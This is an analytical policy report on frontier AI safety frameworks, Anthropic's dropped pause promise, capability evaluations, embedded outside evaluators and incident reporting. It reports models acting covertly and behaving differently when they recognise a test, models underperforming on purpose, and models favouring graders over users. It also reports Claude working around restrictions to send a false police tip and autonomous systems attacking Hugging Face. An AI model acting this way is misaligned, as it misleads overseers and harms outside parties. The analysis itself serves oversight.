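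*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this "Race to the Top" can work without a law. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks the standard Anthropic sets is still badly inadequate. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up AI development to stay influential, so its rivals have to copy its pace as well as its precautions.

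The automatic triggers in the 2024 paper apply the if-then idea to law, with rules that tighten or relax as AI progresses. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees, but it would have to persuade a legislature to change a trigger set in law. However, an official who waits for certainty that a model has reached the milestone for a trigger may act too late.

The most developed recent if-then proposal concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately "pacing" this research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thought "pacing" was too vague and gave it an if-then form. In its 2026 report, IFP proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. If a company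 crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into useful products, safety research or society's defences against AI-enabled attacks.

The federal government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would write the guidelines after consulting companies, including foreign ones. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the commitments attached to them, how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. IFP hopes that thresholds will make compromise easier, because people who don't expect an explosion in capabilities lose little by agreeing to rules that apply only if one happens.

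IFP's proposal is much softer than the scientists' automatic triggers. IFP doesn't set any threshold itself, doesn't think the present level of automation justifies slowing down, and doesn't ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. Crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider moving resources. Some evidence supports this caution. Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster progress since its Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. But in IFP's most worrying scenario, large jumps in capability arrive every week or even every day, which would leave officials very little time to decide whether to move resources.

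### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, describe the safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the threshold. This is a complete if-then commitment, and it counts as a voluntary pledge on the five-grade scale. Its main weakness is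 that each company sets its own thresholds.

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI posted a draft as the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Before publishing the final version, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

Google DeepMind had a framework, but 60 British parliamentarians accused it in August 2025 of breaking the Seoul promises on transparency. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. The company said it was honouring its commitments. California and New York have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a framework.

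### Five frameworks compared

Anthropic's policy is comparable to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so the dates show which version is meant. xAI is now part of SpaceX.

| Company | Thresholds | Safeguards due | When it would stop |
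|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Basic and novel chemical or biological weapons; AI sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research | ASL-3 protections for weapons; monitoring, security projects and published risk reports for the rest | Delays if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety measures; otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, before release; at Critical, during development too | Holds a model back until safeguards are sufficient, but may relax them if a rival releases a risky system |
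| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of control, with earlier alert levels | Security measures and a safety case | Delays release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model would uniquely enable a listed cyber, chemical or biological catastrophe | Measures that bring the risk down to "moderate" before release | Does not release at High; stops development at Critical |
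| xAI, August 2025 | Fixed scores on public and internal tests | Filters for dangerous requests, and training for honesty | May shut a system down in an emergency; no promise to pause development |

Meta had the plainest stopping rule, but it covered only models that would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta's would not uniquely enable it, so a competitor's careless release could loosen Meta's rule. xAI set the most precise limits. It aimed to keep its models from answering more than one in 20 of a set of restricted biology questions, and to keep their dishonesty rate below one in two on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Precise limits are easier for outsiders to check, but the dishonesty limit would still allow a model that lied in 49% of those tests.

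The companies also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Bengio and colleagues named large-scale persuasion as a dangerous capability in May 2024. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September. Anthropic originally required stricter safeguards for models capable of self-replication, another of the scientists' examples. Since October 2024 it has required only further testing and faster preparation, because it decided that self-replication at its original threshold did not justify ASL-3 protections.

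### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the 2023 paper appeared. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic accepted that this would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

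On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. Most of the stricter safeguards are in the recommendations. For automated research, for example, they include security strong enough to protect a model's weights against the most capable states, and controls that even the company's chief executive could not bypass.

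Anthropic's reason is that safety depends on every developer. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost.

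Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He thinks people wrongly got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure. But the scientists wanted interim commitments that would hold while regulation was missing and companies were racing, and Anthropic gave those two conditions as its reasons for withdrawing the promise.

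The argument about rivals is still serious, but any company near the frontier can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's Race to the Top, which relies on one company's example changing how the others behave. The two views are consistent only if rivals will copy easy practices, such as admitting outside evaluators, but not hard ones, such as pausing. That is plausible, but it would mean that leading by example won't produce a pause when one is needed.

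Anthropic replaced the general promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race between several companies in which at least one lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. In that situation, the policy allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to.

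Other companies had already included clauses about rivals in their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These clauses make sense for each company individually, but the least careful frontier developer can then affect the others' safety standards.

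On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the company's risk-taking. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

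The most detailed scoring is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues. They scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

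The study also found that a company adopting the best practices from all twelve documents would score only 52%. This is a problem for the plan to turn the best commitments into standards for everyone, since those standards would meet only about half of the criteria. However, the study measures documents rather than conduct, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. It also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

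Fewer studies have examined whether companies complied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on whether their public record matched an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onward. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, though some of them may have good security that they haven't disclosed and that the study therefore couldn't count.

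The closest thing to the independent scrutiny the scientists requested has come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

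The terms of such reviews limit how much outsiders learn. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review of another part of its August report, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In November, METR published a study based on much deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers to speed up.

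Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its mission, can also request a review, but it had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz went through that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

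Companies have best kept their commitments on biological weapons. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model had reached the threshold that required them. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology as a precaution and released it with the matching safeguards. Both commitments worked as the scientists had hoped, and the companies accepted that they would block some legitimate questions from biologists.

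Keeping the safeguards working has been harder. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic revised its past risk assessment upward, though no higher than "low". If a framework requires companies to check only that a safeguard exists, they would miss this kind of unintentional failure.

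Anthropic has since improved the way it looks for such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The system was meant to find at least as much as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's reward programme. Anthropic set this goal itself and also judged whether it had been met.

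Anthropic has also changed a safeguard shortly before it was due. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft, and that few employees could steal a model. This reasoning may well be right, but a company that can change the required safeguards a week before they apply will always be able to comply.

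Ambiguous wording can have the same effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting against its developers' wishes, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had left them out. OpenAI replied that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. An outside reviewer could have caught the ambiguity beforehand.

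#### The threshold for automated research

Automated research has been the hardest test of if-then commitments so far, and Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for it. The company introduced the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced it in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, and revised it again in April and July. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out a crossing with confidence.

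Under the current definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, models improve by a factor of nine, so at double the pace they would improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

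In August 2026, Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version of Anthropic's report. No method of measuring AI progress is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, interpreted its findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

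On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In the document for its newest model, dated 9 November, Anthropic had written that the model did not appear to cross the threshold by itself.

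Acting on an expectation is sensible, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But it also makes the decision hard to check, because the forecasts for future models are among the material Anthropic would not let METR publish. A government that wrote automatic triggers into law would have the same choice between measurements that arrive late and forecasts that only the developer can see.

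Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything, whereas the 2023 policy would have required a company to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. Anthropic's plans for this point include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats, running ambitious security projects, and testing its models' behaviour more systematically. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

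Three weeks later Anthropic did hold a model back, but for a different reason. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed the release by six weeks and limited its own staff's use of the model because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. He also said Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones.

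Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence that a company will make a real sacrifice when its safeguards aren't ready. But Anthropic chose the delay, and could end it without breaking any promise. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", and would prefer a law under which the government decides when to pause training.

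## What would mandatory evaluations and government insight require?

Under the law Amodei would prefer, the government would decide when a company must pause, so officials would need to know what the company has built. To inform them, Bengio and colleagues wanted outside auditors to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and developers to be required to tell regulators which systems exist and what goes wrong with them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, which is closer to the outside testing Bengio and colleagues wanted than either company had come before. But the companies wrote the terms, and very little of what the evaluators learn has to reach a government.

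### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluator starts with a way a model could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a bank's network, and divides it into tasks that can be scored. The evaluator then tries to get the best possible performance from the model, which is called elicitation. This can involve giving the model software tools, rewriting the instructions many times, or training it further. Finally, the evaluator compares the scores with a baseline, such as what people achieve without the model, and with a threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic's biological weapons trial for Claude Opus 4 followed this pattern.

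A model that does well on the tasks almost certainly has the ability, but doing badly is much weaker evidence that it lacks it. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a task. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/300, or 1%. But at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^1000 chance of succeeding at least once, which is more than 99.99%.

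That calculation also assumes the evaluator drew out the model's full ability, which is often doubtful. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues deliberately trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good worked examples often restored the hidden ability.

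This is why the 2024 paper asks for large safety margins. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much uncertainty can remain even when evaluators are skilled and have unusual access. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

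The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The analysis compared the score's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmark | 1.1 to 2.9 |
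| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

All these figures are above 1, so the evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong. But Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and the estimates fall on both sides of 2. METR could not have determined whether the threshold was reached by measuring this index more carefully, because much of the spread comes from the choice of method. If Anthropic had set its warning level at 1.3, all but the lowest of the alternative analyses would have triggered it.

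METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimates apply to well-specified tasks with clear right answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that nobody knows how well these estimates carry over to messier work.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This is a problem for tests of ability, since a model could underperform on purpose, and a bigger problem for tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

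The clearest evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against acting covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that increasing this awareness made covert actions less common and reducing it made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

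Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later studies with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight again affected their behaviour. As reinforcement learning went on, models could also increasingly favour what a grader would prefer over what the user had asked for.

Testing still has some use. An auditor who can read a model's raw reasoning has some chance of noticing when the model has identified a situation as a likely test. An auditor who can examine the model's internal activity may notice this even when the reasoning contains no sign of it. Customers usually can't see the raw reasoning or the internal activity.

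### Four levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can do | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Type inputs and read outputs | Abilities and failures that skilled prompting brings out | Abilities that need further training to appear; how the model reached its answer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Latent abilities, and how easily someone could remove the safeguards | What happens inside the model |
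| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | Attacks that are hard to find by trial and error; signs that the model recognises a test | How the company trained the model and how its staff use it |
| On-site from the start of development | Study early versions, training data, logs and documents, and talk to staff | Faults that arise in training; weak internal controls; risks from unreleased models | Whatever the company withholds or doesn't know itself |

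*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, makes the fullest case against audits that rely only on queries. They argue that an auditor who can only query a model has to search an enormous space of possible inputs by guesswork. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use those calculations to look for inputs that make the model fail. The argument is technically sound, though some of its authors work in evaluation and would gain from deeper access.

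Evaluators ran into these limits early, when METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its 2023 release. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC Evals' conclusion that it would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the risk.

Even full access to a finished model comes too late to catch some dangers. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of the final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, and the danger in that period depends heavily on how well the company monitors the model.

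Outsiders have found weaknesses in how AI companies monitor their own systems. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March 2026, with similar results. Questioning a model would not have exposed these flaws, because they were in the companies' monitoring.

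Access to unpublished documents also matters. In the private version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less sure than in the public version that it was still below its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public report could not have known how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

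Document access doesn't always change the conclusion about risk. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, it found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

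### Trade secrets, security and cost

Anthropic's reason for its redactions is that publication could help other developers speed up. This is a better reason than the usual commercial one, because if the race between companies is itself a danger, publishing one company's methods for speeding up research could make everybody less safe. But it only justifies limiting what auditors publish, not keeping them out or withholding the information from a regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality. Drug companies and banks already give regulators valuable secrets on those terms.

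Evaluators can protect secrets to some degree. METR (2026) sorts its information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

I find the security objection harder to dismiss. Each additional person or laptop with access to a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them, and a small non-profit is an easier target than a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A regulator that held several companies' secrets would attract much more capable attackers.

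On-site access is the scientists' most intrusive demand, but it protects a model's weights better than sending the model to an outside laboratory. Auditors can work on the company's machines, so the weights never have to leave its network.

Cost is a weak objection for frontier developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, while Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in six months. Assessments also require computing power and time from the developer's engineers, but a hundred a year would still be affordable. Trained evaluators are harder to find. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so its growth probably depends more on hiring than on funding.

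### Registration and supercomputer monitoring

Auditors can examine a model only if they know it exists. Under the registration rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed, a regulator would learn during development who is training a large model and on what data. It would also learn about models that a company uses internally and never sells, which the public might otherwise not hear about.

A register would reveal little about what a model can do. Developers often don't know this until training is far along, and they sometimes discover abilities after release. An entry could also be false or late, so a regulator would need a way to check it.

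A regulator could check the register by monitoring supercomputers. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few manufacturers. Data centre operators could report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing, and the regulator could compare those reports with the register.

Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, a figure that appears in American AI legislation. A chip with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, completes 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 such chips completes 4 × 10^19 per second and reaches the threshold in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A regulator would have several weeks to notice a run of this size if it received reports during training.

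However, computing power is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Better methods let a developer get the same performance from less computing, and a company could divide a training run among several data centres to stay under the threshold in each. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. A regulator who monitored only supercomputers could therefore have missed that acceleration.

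The papers also ask for monitoring of model development, without specifying how. At a minimum, a regulator would need regular reports on internal tests and on the share of research done by AI systems. The regulator would still depend on the company to measure both honestly, which is a reason to combine the reports with on-site auditors.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or misled an auditor, and required reports are unlikely to cover either. Legal protection would let employees tell a regulator without losing their jobs. Employees need this protection. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

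Many whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can take a reckless risk with an AI system without breaking any law. A useful law would therefore also have to protect people who report serious danger. Even then, a regulator would hear only about problems that someone inside the company had noticed and found alarming enough to report, so it wouldn't hear about risks that staff and managers both accept.

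### Incident reporting and the false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", as *Fortune* reported that October.

The tip was one of several such cases. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

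Most legal duties to report incidents set a deadline that runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a 15-day deadline would not have shortened the weeks it took Anthropic to notice. To shorten that delay, a law would also have to require developers to keep records of what their AI agents do and search them promptly.

The reporting threshold also matters. Nobody was hurt in Philadelphia, and a law limited to deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk would not have covered the case. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a fault that causes a near miss can later cause a crash. A model that gets round a restriction to send a false tip has this kind of fault, and it could do much more damage if it had access to a power company's controls.

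The main benefit would have come from combining reports across companies, because each company sees mainly its own failures. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on Anthropic's evaluators, writes that cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions have come to light every week or two since late August, several of them at OpenAI. A regulator with all the reports could have noticed the pattern sooner, warned the owners of affected websites and asked the other developers to check their logs.

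It would still have missed incidents that the companies never detected, and a short report may not explain why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, METR published proposals for independent investigations of AI incidents, roughly like those that follow aviation accidents. The proposals include what access investigators might need and how they should share their findings.

Anthropic responded to the incidents by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was sensible, but it also makes the evaluations less realistic, so models may find it easier to recognise that they are being tested.

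### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements of late 2026 developed from a shorter pilot. For a month in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

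Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR's team had started work. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks in the office and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. Sizov's examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are better than those for METR's assessment of research acceleration, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and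 the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its work looks a lot like a contractor's.

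| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people; ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, early versions, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Talking to employees | Encouraged | Free with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Terms not announced |
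| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also delay publication. Its principles for assessors, published in September, ask for time to fix problems before a report comes out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers routinely agree to such delays for flaws that a criminal could exploit. A delay is harder to justify for a finding about a company's conduct, which nobody can exploit and which the public may need to know quickly.

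Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

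Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Still, an employee can discuss a serious concern in substance with Apollo's team only if OpenAI has approved that employee or been told first, so the embedded assessors are a poor substitute for whistleblower protection.

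The two companies now provide much of the on-site access that the scientists requested in the 2024 paper, and some of the white-box access. Apollo can study early versions of models, which is close to access from the start of development. But the scientists wanted regulators to require all this of every frontier developer, whereas these two companies pledged it voluntarily, each to evaluators it had chosen.

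Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies, and the organisation works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. The charge of dependence seems overstated to me, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment and has twice publicly criticised the company's reasoning about automated research. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, but those examiners work for the government and have legal powers.

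A voluntary system also lets a company choose when to take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British government institute for testing.

Governments can't count on seeing the results of private audits either. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. In its reply a week later, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

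## Should developers have to prove safety and pay for harm?

The House of Commons committee can't check whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't have to show the committee that they are safe. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to have to prove their models are safe by making a safety case. They doubted that testing alone would catch dangerous models, so they didn't want future powerful systems to be treated as "safe unless proven unsafe". They also wanted developers to be legally liable for some of the harm their models cause.

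### When the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof matters most when nobody can show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. For example, METR found the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. A regulator who strictly required Anthropic to prove safety would have rejected the report and blocked a model that was probably safe. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, it would have had no grounds to object, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its argument.

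The main drawback of requiring developers to prove safety is that the rule can block safe models. The scientists expect this to affect mostly the strongest systems, since it's easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much. The rule, like the automatic triggers, could therefore win support from people who expect AI progress to stall.

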